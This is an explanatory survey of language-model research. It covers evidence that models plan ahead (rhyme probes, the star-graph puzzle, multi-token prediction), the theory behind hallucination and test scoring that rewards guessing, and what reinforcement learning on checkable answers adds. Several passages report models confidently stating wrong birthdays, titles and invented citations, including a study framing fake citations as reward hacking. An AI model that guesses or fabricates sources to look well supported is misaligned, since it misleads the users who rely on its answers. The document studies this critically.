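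Probes also suggest that larger models prepare more for the rhyme at the line break. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) describes probes that predict the coming rhyme word from a model's activations. In the Gemma 3 family, the probes were more accurate at the line break than at the first token of the new line, by up to 11 percentage points for the 1-billion-parameter model and 38 points for the 27-billion-parameter model. Yet a model can rhyme without much preparation. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), the larger Qwen 3 models rhymed more than half the time but used little planning in couplets.

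### Preparation and by-products

A model's activations can contain information about a later token even if the model didn't compute it to predict that token. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for this information. In pre-caching, the model computes something that is useful for a later token but doesn't help with the present one. In breadcrumbs, the model computes what it needs for the present token, and the result happens to be useful later too. For instance, recognising that a text is a recipe helps a model predict both the next word and words several sentences away.

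To measure the difference, the researchers used myopic training. The network can still use its earlier states, but the loss at later tokens no longer affects how it learns to compute them. This training can still produce breadcrumbs, but it doesn't reward pre-caching.

The first experiment used a task that rewards pre-caching. The network read sequences of random numbers x. At most positions it only had to repeat the current number, but at a few it had to give the sum of sin(10x) for the ten previous numbers. A two-layer network struggles to calculate ten sines at once, so it helps to calculate each one when its number arrives. Even when only 1% of positions required a sum, ordinary training reduced the error to 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero. Probes confirmed that the ordinary network was storing the sines in advance, although it never needed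 about 90% of them.

On ordinary text the difference was much smaller. A network of 124 million parameters had a loss of 3.28 nats after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. A network that couldn't read earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. Myopic training therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which suggests that most of the useful information was breadcrumbs. Wu and colleagues also tested models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and found that pre-caching became more important with size.

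But size can't be the only influence. Rofin and colleagues trained tiny networks on simple children's stories and found a gap about six times as large, with a loss of 2.53 nats after ordinary training and 3.29 after myopic training. The myopic networks represented grammar about as well as the ordinarily trained ones, so pre-caching must have helped with something else.

The same researchers looked for a link between pre-caching and prediction further ahead in Gemma 2 2B. They measured whether removing each feature mainly changed the next prediction or later ones. The features that contributed most to predicting tokens up to five places ahead tended to be those with a strong effect on the next token. This result supports the breadcrumbs explanation. It also implies that decoding a future word with a probe doesn't necessarily show that the model planned it. Changing Claude's "rabbit" features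 gave stronger evidence of planning, because it altered both the ending and the way the line led up to it.

### A puzzle with one hard step

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle that an ordinary next-token learner should find easy but doesn't. A star graph has a central node from which several separate paths lead outwards. In a small example, node 5 is the centre and there are two paths:

5 → 8 → 2 → 9

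5 → 3 → 7 → 1

The prompt lists the connections in random order, then gives the start (5) and a goal (say, 1). The correct answer is "5, 3, 7, 1". The only difficult step is the choice between 8 and 3. A solver can choose correctly by working backwards, since only 7 leads to 1 and only 3 leads to 7.

During training, teacher forcing shows the network the correct answer up to the token it has to predict. Once it has seen 3, it can find 7 by looking for the connection that begins with 3, and find 1 the same way, without needing the goal for either step. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

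After the network has learned the shortcut, its loss is close to zero at every step except the first. At that step it gives each path a probability of one half, so its loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. To do better, it has to learn the whole backward search from this one token. A single wrong lookup leads it to an irrelevant node, where it does no better than guessing, so getting only some of the lookups right doesn't reduce the loss. If each lookup has ten candidate operations, a path that needs three lookups allows 1,000 combinations, and one that needs 18 allows 10¹⁸.

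The researchers trained networks on 200,000 graphs of the same shape, each with new node numbers, and compared three methods. In ordinary training, the network predicted the path from start to goal. In the second method, it predicted the path backwards, from goal to start. In the third, called teacherless training, the researchers replaced the answer in the input with dummy tokens, so the network had to predict all the answer's tokens from the prompt alone. The table gives the share of completely correct paths for the largest network, GPT-2 Large. Path lengths include the central node.

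| Training | 2 paths of 5 nodes | 2 paths of 20 | 5 paths of 5 | 10 paths of 5 | 20 paths of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the first step | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Ordinary | 48.9% | 49.2% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 3.5% |
| Reversed answers | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Teacherless | 99.9% | 0% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 0% |

The ordinary network chose the first step no better than chance, although it had fitted its training examples. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the network almost always followed that path to the end, whether or not it led to the goal. This confirms that the network had learned the shortcut.

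Reversing the answers solved the problem because each step then required only one lookup, which the loss scored separately. Teacherless training removed the shortcut. The network learned the last nodes first and worked back towards the start, although the training didn't specify that order. But this training was often too difficult. Among the smaller networks trained from random weights, only one transformer learned the task this way, and only on the simplest graph. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that the method didn't work consistently.

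The puzzle shows that next-token training can fail to find a solution that the network is able to represent. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same failure could affect fiction, where a writer may have to plan the resolution before describing the conflict. They didn't test this idea or try much larger models.

The couplets show that next-token training can teach some planning, probably in part because even an incomplete plan improves predictions. A model that narrows the ending down to "rabbit" or "habit" can already predict the words before it slightly better, whereas half a backward search is useless in the star graph. Writing out intermediate steps can also help. If a model first writes the path backwards and then gives the answer forwards, no single token requires the whole search. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest training on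 such written steps, though they doubt that anyone could easily provide them for a task like writing stories.

### Do errors accumulate?

The star graph shows a failure of learning. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made a separate criticism about generation in a 2024 lecture. He argued that if a model has a 1% chance of error on each token, it has only a 13% chance of getting 200 tokens right. This assumes that errors are independent, that they can't be corrected later, and that there is only one correct answer.

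Bachmann and Nagarajan used star graphs to test how much errors accumulate, by giving a network the first step of the path. It then completed nearly every path correctly, including paths of 40 nodes. The chance that it had made no mistakes shrank exponentially along the path, but very slowly. With an error rate of 0.01% per step, for example, all 40 steps are correct 99.6% of the time. In the original puzzle, where the network had to choose the first step itself, it got that step wrong and then followed the wrong path almost perfectly, so errors accumulating over a long answer can't explain its failure.

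Self-correction changes the calculation more fundamentally. Suppose that a model still goes wrong with a probability of 1% at each token, but that once it has gone wrong, it has a 20% chance of recovering at each later token. The share of the time that it spends off track then settles at

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20) ≈ 4.8%

This share stays the same however long the text becomes, whereas without recovery the chance of still being on track falls towards zero. The numbers are only an illustration, but they show that the exponential decline depends on assuming that the model cannot recover from mistakes.

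A model can correct a mistake in a draft or a chain of reasoning, but one wrong digit makes a telephone number useless. Recovery also requires the model to recognise the mistake. This is easy in a star graph, because a wrong path ends at the wrong node, and a program could go back and try the other first steps. But the program would then be doing the search, with the network only looking up connections. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that checking and backtracking can't supply a plan that the network never learned.

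### When the graph is in the weights

A later version of the star-graph puzzle had the opposite result. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) used one huge graph instead of listing a new graph in every prompt. The training data contained each connection as a separate example, in both directions, along with complete paths to some of the end nodes. The researchers then gave the network other end nodes and tested whether it could find the path from the centre to each one.

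Networks trained only on single connections and the first steps of 75% of the paths could predict the first steps of the remaining paths. Their accuracy reached up to 100%, on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. The tested paths shared no connections with the training paths, so the networks couldn't have assembled the answers from paths they had seen.

If the network had stored the connections as a list, it would have had to trace each path backwards through several lookups, which ordinary training failed to teach in the original puzzle. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that it stored them differently, in what they call geometric memory. A network represents each node as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Nodes on the same path ended up close together, even if no training example had contained both of them. The network could therefore find the first step by picking the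 centre's neighbour closest to the end node, without tracing the whole path.

This geometric arrangement emerged even in networks trained only on single connections, and the researchers can't fully explain why. The networks had enough capacity to store the connections as a list, and on very small graphs a list formed after two training steps, while the geometric arrangement took about 100. When the researchers kept the nodes' representations fixed at random values, the networks could still memorise the connections of small graphs but failed to learn the path-finding task.

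Next-token training can therefore teach a network to find paths through a graph it has learned thoroughly, though the same kind of training failed when each prompt contained a new graph. Success also depended on details of the training; on the large graphs, for instance, the researchers had to include the connections in both directions. They note that the evidence so far comes from symbolic tasks, and that tests of similar reasoning in ordinary language have had mixed results.

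### Predicting several tokens at once

Developers can also reward looking ahead directly. In multi-token prediction, the model predicts the next token as usual, and additional layers use the same internal state to predict the tokens after it. For a model trained to predict K tokens ahead, the loss at position n is

−ln p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁ … xₙ) − ln p(xₙ₊₂ | x₁ … xₙ) − … − ln p(xₙ₊ₖ | x₁ … xₙ)

The model makes the later predictions without access to the tokens in between, which makes the Clever Hans cheat harder to use. In the version Zhong and colleagues studied, the extra layers are used only in training, and the finished model generates one token at a time.

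Training a model to predict tokens beyond the next one changes what it represents. Zhong and colleagues trained networks to find routes through random graphs, then compared their internal states at positions that had different next tokens but the same token two steps ahead. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, these states were more similar than random pairs by 0.03 with next-token training and by 0.21 when the network also predicted the token two steps ahead.

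Multi-token prediction can also create false shortcuts this way. Suppose the training data contain only the routes A → C → E and B → D → E. A network that has to predict two steps ahead learns that both C and D lead to E. In a simple model, Zhong and colleagues found that training to predict E two steps after A also strengthened the link from A to D, even though the data contain no such step.

Whether a model plans ahead may depend as much on the task as on how many tokens it is trained to predict at once. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared networks trained to predict one token with networks trained to predict several. On a long path-finding task, both held comparatively large amounts of information about distant tokens before producing the next one. On sequences generated by an artificial grammar, this information faded steadily with distance.

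For some problems, training a network to predict a few more tokens ahead isn't enough. In a star graph with paths of 20 nodes, a network trained to predict four tokens ahead would still have to trace the path back through at least 15 connections to identify even the fourth node after the centre.

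## Birthdays and dissertation titles: factual accuracy

Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday the way a solver can work out the path through a star graph from the connections in the prompt. A model must have learned the date in training or read it in a document, and models often give a date when they have done neither. In May 2025, researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each chatbot gave a different wrong title, and the dates they gave were 2002, 2005 and 2007, respectively. The real year was 2001.

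Researchers call plausible false statements like these hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the two cases to introduce a theory that pretraining leads to false statements even if the training data contain none, and that hallucinations survive later training because most tests of language models reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revised the theory for *Nature* and added experiments.

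### Why generating is harder than checking

The argument starts with the simpler task of telling true statements from false ones. A classifier has to mark each statement in a test set as valid or invalid. Half of the statements come from the training data, which is assumed to be free of errors, and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random.

Any base model can serve as this classifier, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are E plausible falsehoods, the classifier accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/E and rejects it otherwise. Both kinds of mistake imply that the model generates false text:

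1. The classifier accepts a falsehood. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2E) of the test set, because all E of them share half of it equally. But the model gives this one a probability above 1/E, so it generates the falsehood more than twice as often as the test set contains it.
2. The classifier rejects true statements. Suppose these make up 5% of the test set, and therefore 10% of the training text. If the model is calibrated, about 10% of the text it generates also falls below the threshold. True statements can account for little of that text, because they are far fewer than the falsehoods and each has a probability of at most 1/E. Nearly all of the 10% is therefore false.

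In both cases the rate of false output is about twice the rate of misclassification. With V for the number of valid statements, the exact result is

rate of false output ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

For birthdays, V/E is small because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of training text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it. If these shares were 50% and 40%, raising the probabilities of all statements above the threshold by the same factor, then rescaling, would lower the loss. Minimising the cross-entropy loss should therefore make δ small, as long as the network can make such an adjustment.

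The bound is useful because the causes of classifier errors are well understood. Spelling follows patterns, so a classifier can learn to recognise mistakes, and base models rarely misspell words. Counting letters also follows a rule, but some models represent it poorly. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 spelled the word out first and counted correctly. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a classifier cannot recognise the right date for a person who is not in its training data.

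Kalai and colleagues point out in the preprint that the theory does not depend on predicting text word by word. A method that learned to produce whole documents at once would face the same bound if it matched the distribution of its training text. The bound depends on calibration. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no factual errors, but it would have a high loss, because real documents usually state the date.

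### Two hundred birthdays seen once

For facts without a pattern, the theory gives an estimate of the error rate. If the training data contain 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday, the estimate is 200/1,000, or 20%.

The reason is easiest to see by removing one statement at a time. In 200 of the 1,000 cases, the remaining 999 statements don't mention that person's birthday. A further statement from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of concerning somebody new. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating how much a sample has missed. The errors fall on the people the model has never met, and the once-seen birthdays only show how many such people to expect. A model can memorise all 200 of them and still guess when it meets a new name. Since a guess is right once in 365 times, the expected error rate is

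0.20 × 364/365 ≈ 19.9%

The formal theorem subtracts some corrections. With probability of at least 99%, for N training examples of which a share s are once-seen facts,

rate of false output ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The example above is too small for the theorem to guarantee anything, because with 1,000 examples the third term is about 2.4 and the bound falls below zero. With 10 million examples and the same share of once-seen birthdays, the term shrinks to 0.04, and a calibrated model must state a wrong birthday at least 15% of the time. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves that this bound is close to the best possible. A method that memorises every date in the data and guesses all dates with equal probability for everyone else is calibrated, and its error rate would be at most about 20.4%.

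The theorem assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to every other fact, that there is only one way to write it, and that questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the training data contain mistakes or state facts in several ways. But other facts often provide clues to the answer, which can reduce errors. For example, a person's first name and profession help in guessing the year they were born, but are almost no help in guessing the day.

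Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the estimate by training simple statistical models on 10,000 statements about films and varying the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The rate rose as predicted, but the share can't be used directly as the hallucination rate.

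They then repeated as little as 5% of the training examples, which made the models overconfident about the facts in them. This reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and it also reduced hallucination in tests on fine-tuned transformers. Developers usually remove duplicates, partly to limit verbatim memorisation, so reducing hallucination this way can conflict with that aim.

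Giving up calibration may not be enough to avoid errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied Kalai and Santosh Vempala's earlier version of the theory, which has no prompts. They proved that a model that produces statements outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more data alone can't prevent this. But they keep the earlier theory's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for sums, because a model that can add can give a correct answer a higher probability than a wrong one, even if it has seen neither.

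### Stored facts that a question doesn't retrieve

References to books and papers do not fit the estimate well. Authors publicise their work, so most titles appear many times, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does, and experiments on how networks store facts support this.

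One example is the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. A model that has learned "A is B" may fail when the question starts from B. GPT-4 could name the mother of a celebrity such as Tom Cruise in 79% of cases, but when given the mother's name it could name the child in only 33%. A database would answer both questions from the same entry. In a network trained to predict from left to right, the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" trains the model to predict her name from his but does not directly train it to predict his from hers, and texts that start with her are rare.

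A model's ability to answer questions about a fact also depends on how varied the wording of the training text is. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks on biographies of invented people. When each person had only one biography, a network could learn to reproduce the text and still fail to answer questions about it, even after training on questions about other people. When each biography appeared in several wordings, with its sentences in different orders, the network could usually answer.

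If a biography appears in only one wording, the network can lower its loss by linking the birthplace to all the words that come before it. A question doesn't contain those words, so it doesn't lead the model to recall the birthplace. When the wording varies, the person's name is the most reliable clue, which encourages the network to link the birthplace to the name. A model can therefore answer an ordinary question wrongly even when the fact is in its weights and a test can extract the passage that contains it.

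### Exams that reward guessing

Unlike a base model, an assistant doesn't have to reproduce the distribution of its training text, so post-training could teach it to say "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise guess. Several methods reduce hallucinations, and Kalai and colleagues attribute their limited success to how developers compare models.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave little. Developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and models, so a change that reduces false answers can look worse if it also reduces right ones.

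The *Nature* article compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The models answered first without instructions about scoring, and then with the instruction to make their best guess.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
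| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In the first comparison, o4-mini was more accurate overall, but GPT-5-mini gave only about a quarter as many wrong answers. When GPT-5-mini answered, it was right 43% of the time, compared with 21% for o4-mini. When both had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. Guessing raised its share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9 points, so most of its earlier abstentions had been justified.

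These figures also counter an objection in *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), which argues that incentives can change only a transformer's style, because it has to produce some continuation and has no mechanism for withholding an answer. But the tokens it has to produce can form the sentence "I don't know". GPT-5-mini abstained on most of the questions, and did so far less often when instructed to guess.

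### A price for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that a test should state a confidence threshold t in each question and score the answers accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability c of being right, its expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint gives this penalty as 2 by mistake.) The expected score is then c − 3(1 − c), or 4c − 3, so answering pays only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

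| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea that some university entrance exams use. Kalai and colleagues' new idea is to state the penalty in the question, so that the same model can guess in a quiz and hold back when a mistake would have serious consequences. They also want to add this rule to the main tests instead of creating more tests for hallucination, because developers pay most attention to the main ones.

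To see how scoring affects the choice of methods, they tried a simple remedy on four leading models of early 2026. The model answers each question twice, and if it judges the two answers to be inconsistent, it says "I don't know". Under ordinary scoring the remedy reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the remedy helped all four models at every penalty tested, including zero. (At zero penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers and didn't abstain.)

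Stating the rule did not make the models cautious enough. They generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the remedy, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered.

Developers can also use such scores as rewards in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that a model trained with stated thresholds had competitive calibration and largely kept its other abilities. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages the reward over all thresholds, which leads to a rule for a model that states its confidence p:

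score = correct − (p − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the squared term subtracts 0.21 points on average when the stated confidence is 70%, and 0.30 when it is 100%. The average reward is therefore highest when the stated confidence is accurate.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) warns that such training can stall when a model is allowed to abstain. If the model abstains on every attempt at a question, all the attempts earn the same score, so the training method has no better attempt to reinforce.

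### Information about what a model can answer

A model can abstain at the right times only if its internal states distinguish answers it can retrieve from ones it would invent. Calibration is one sign that they do. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions and found that, before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave to its answers closely matched how often they were right. After reinforcement learning, the match was noticeably worse. Unlike the pretraining loss, the reward doesn't favour probabilities that match frequencies.

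Multiple-choice answers are single letters, so calibration on them is close to what the training loss measures directly. The correct answer to an open question can be worded in many ways, so *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) groups a model's sampled answers by meaning. If 70% of them mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris counts as 70%. Base models were calibrated in this sense too, across several sets of questions, although nobody had trained them to be. Training models to follow instructions with reinforcement learning removed this calibration, and so did letting them reason in writing before they answered.

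Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to whether the model can predict, at the start of an answer, how its answers will be distributed over the possible meanings. If it can, training tends to correct any mismatch between that distribution and the data. Before a long calculation, the model can't yet predict which answer it will reach, so the same correction doesn't work.

Calibration doesn't prevent false answers. A base model that gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated about an unknown birthday. But a program that samples from those probabilities still prints a single date, so the reader doesn't see the uncertainty.

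Anthropic's researchers found part of a mechanism that leads Claude 3.5 Haiku to decline questions. The features involved were active by default. When a question named somebody well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppressed these features and the model answered. For the invented name Michael Batkin, the model replied that it didn't know. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, it answered that Batkin played chess, which shows that the features influence whether the model answers.

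The same mechanism can cause hallucinations when the model recognises a name but doesn't have the requested fact. When the model was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that other people had written. His name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal.

There is similar evidence for invented references. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) trained a probe on the activations of Tülu 3 8B, an open model, as it processed citations it had written. Given one real and one invented citation from questions not used in training, the probe would rank them correctly 89% of the time. A probe trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations. The model's activations therefore contain a signal related to invention, but it doesn't seem to be a general signal of falsehood. Nobody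 has shown that the signal affects what this model writes.

### Rewards or imitation?

The *Nature* article shows that common tests reward guessing and give lower scores to models that abstain. It doesn't measure how much of the hallucination in current models these incentives caused. Naboulsi looked for the incentives' effect by comparing twelve versions of open models at different stages of training on 900 questions about law, medicine and computer science.

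Post-trained models invented sources far more often than base models. The form of the request also had opposite effects on the two groups:

| Request | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 15.8% | 39.5% |
| Longer answer, no mention of sources | not given | 47.1% |
| Answer with citations | 2.5% | 68.9% |

The figures are the share of answers with at least one invented source. Asking for citations increased invention much more than asking for a longer answer did, so length alone can't explain the effect. The fall among base models didn't extend to a fourth one that Naboulsi added later, Qwen 2.5 72B, whose rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%.

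These results fit the idea that post-training rewards answers that look well supported. But most of the increase had appeared by the end of the first stage, in which a model imitates chosen answers, before any training on people's preferences. Naboulsi also predicted that the increase would be largest for questions whose real sources are obscure, and it wasn't. A simpler explanation is that post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so they supply citations when asked, whether or not they can retrieve real ones. Only an experiment that changes the reward during training could distinguish the two explanations. The measurements also have a weakness, because another language model judged which citations were real and only one person checked its judgements.

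Other researchers think that no incentive could solve the problem completely. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no computable model can answer every possible question correctly. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a database and a calculator could answer the questions it covers and say "I don't know" to the rest. Both can be true because the proof counts "I don't know" as a failure to give the right answer, while Kalai and colleagues don't count it as a hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) adds that a small model can find it easier to know its limits. A model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in that language, while one that has learned a little has to judge each time whether it knows enough to answer.

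### What looking things up changes

Many products search the web or a private database before answering and put the documents they find in the prompt. If the prompt contains an obituary that states a date of birth, the model only has to find and copy the date, which is a general skill it can learn from many examples. The theorem about once-seen facts then no longer limits the answer, because the theorem applies to cases where that information is missing.

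Retrieval replaces this problem with others. The search may find nothing, an unreliable page or a page about another person with the same name, and the model may misread a good page. Even a tool that searches the right collection may not retrieve the right document. Naboulsi cites a study by Magesh and colleagues in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, although they searched a database of court decisions first.

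Some questions also can't be answered by searching, such as the birthday of someone who has never published it. The model must then either guess or abstain, as it would without a search engine. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that their analysis of incentives also applies to systems with retrieval.

### Error rates in 2026

Artificial Analysis tests how much models can recall about business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the test began in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

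The table shows the most accurate model at three points in 2026. The first two rows come from earlier results by Artificial Analysis, and the third from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October version that dropped questions most models could answer. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the accuracy and the net score. The last column subtracts 3 points for each wrong answer, which is the penalty for a threshold of 75%.

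| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Score with penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | −54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | −5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 43 |

Wrong answers fell by two thirds from the first model to the third, even though the third model's questions were harder. The share of partial answers and abstentions hardly changed, so nearly all of this improvement came from more right answers. When Claude Fable 5.2 didn't give a right answer, it gave a wrong one 57% of the time. With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, for a threshold of 90%, its score would be −29, so a user for whom a mistake is that harmful would be better off with no answers. The model might have abstained more if the questions had stated such a penalty.

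Other models abstain much more readily. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't right. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, at 4%. A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, which has under 2 billion parameters, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

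## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers: when the objective changes

Developers use reinforcement learning on checkable answers, also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, mainly for mathematics and programming. The model attempts each problem several times. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. This method is a central part of training reasoning models, which write out a long solution before they answer.

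### Two objectives

Pretraining and reinforcement learning optimise different quantities:

cross-entropy loss (to minimise) = average of −ln p(text), over texts in the training data

expected reward (to maximise) = average of r(answer), over answers the model writes itself

Here r is the reward. If r is always 0 or 1, the expected reward on a problem is the probability that the model solves it. Unlike the first formula, the second contains no reference text.

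Suppose a base model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. A common algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. In a group of 100 attempts with one success, the average reward is 0.01, so the successful attempt is 0.99 above the average and each of the others is 0.01 below it. The algorithm raises the probability of every token in the successful attempt, even tokens that didn't help, and slightly lowers the probability of the failed attempts. If each round doubled the odds of a correct solution, they would rise from 1:99 to 1,024:99 after ten rounds, a success rate of 91%.

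Progress is slow at first because the model has to produce a solution before it can learn from one. Let p be the probability that the model produces a particular solution, and let s be the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A small increase in s raises the expected reward at the rate p(1 − p). If the solution were in the pretraining data, the same increase would lower the loss on it at the rate 1 − p. When p = 0.01, these rates are 0.0099 for the reward and 0.99 for the written solution, so the written solution gives a signal 100 times as strong. When p = 0, the reward gives no signal.

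*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by rewarding models for producing an exact film quotation. The table shows how often four models produced the quotation before and after training.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
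| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation, so it never received a reward. After fine-tuning on the quotation, the model produced it 42.8% of the time, and reinforcement learning then raised that rate to 100%.

### Predicting a move and choosing a move

Downes (2026), in *“Next-token predictor” is the wrong mental model for LLMs*, quotes the blogger Garrin McGoldrick's comparison of two chess systems. One predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other chooses the move most likely to win, and also learns from games it generates itself. Both output a move, but McGoldrick thinks it would be strange to call the second a next-move predictor.

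Training a system to predict expert moves and training it to win produce different play when the most common move isn't the best one. If 95% of grandmasters would play a safe move and 5% a winning sacrifice, a perfect predictor gives the sacrifice a probability of 5%, while the system trained to win plays it every time.

Reinforcement learning makes a language model more like the second system, but the comparison doesn't show how far the model can move beyond its human examples. Programs that play Go have found new strategies by playing against themselves. But a language model explores by sampling from probabilities it learned from existing text, so reinforcement learning might only make it more likely to produce solutions it could already produce occasionally.

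### More reliable or more capable?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this possibility with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, so

pass@100 = 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

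A model can therefore look weak on one attempt and strong on a hundred. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem but lowers it to zero on the other. The average scores are then:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 2% | 87% |
| Trained | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base and trained versions of Qwen 2.5, with up to 32 billion parameters, and of Llama 3.1 8B on several sets of mathematics problems. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva set, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. Tests on programming and on problems with images gave similar results, although most of those comparisons started from models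 that had already learned to follow instructions.

The base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could solve from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. It also assigned a fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. They concluded that the training made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones.

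A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate solutions written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model at every k. Unlike training on rewards, next-token training on better text extended the range of problems the model could solve in this comparison.

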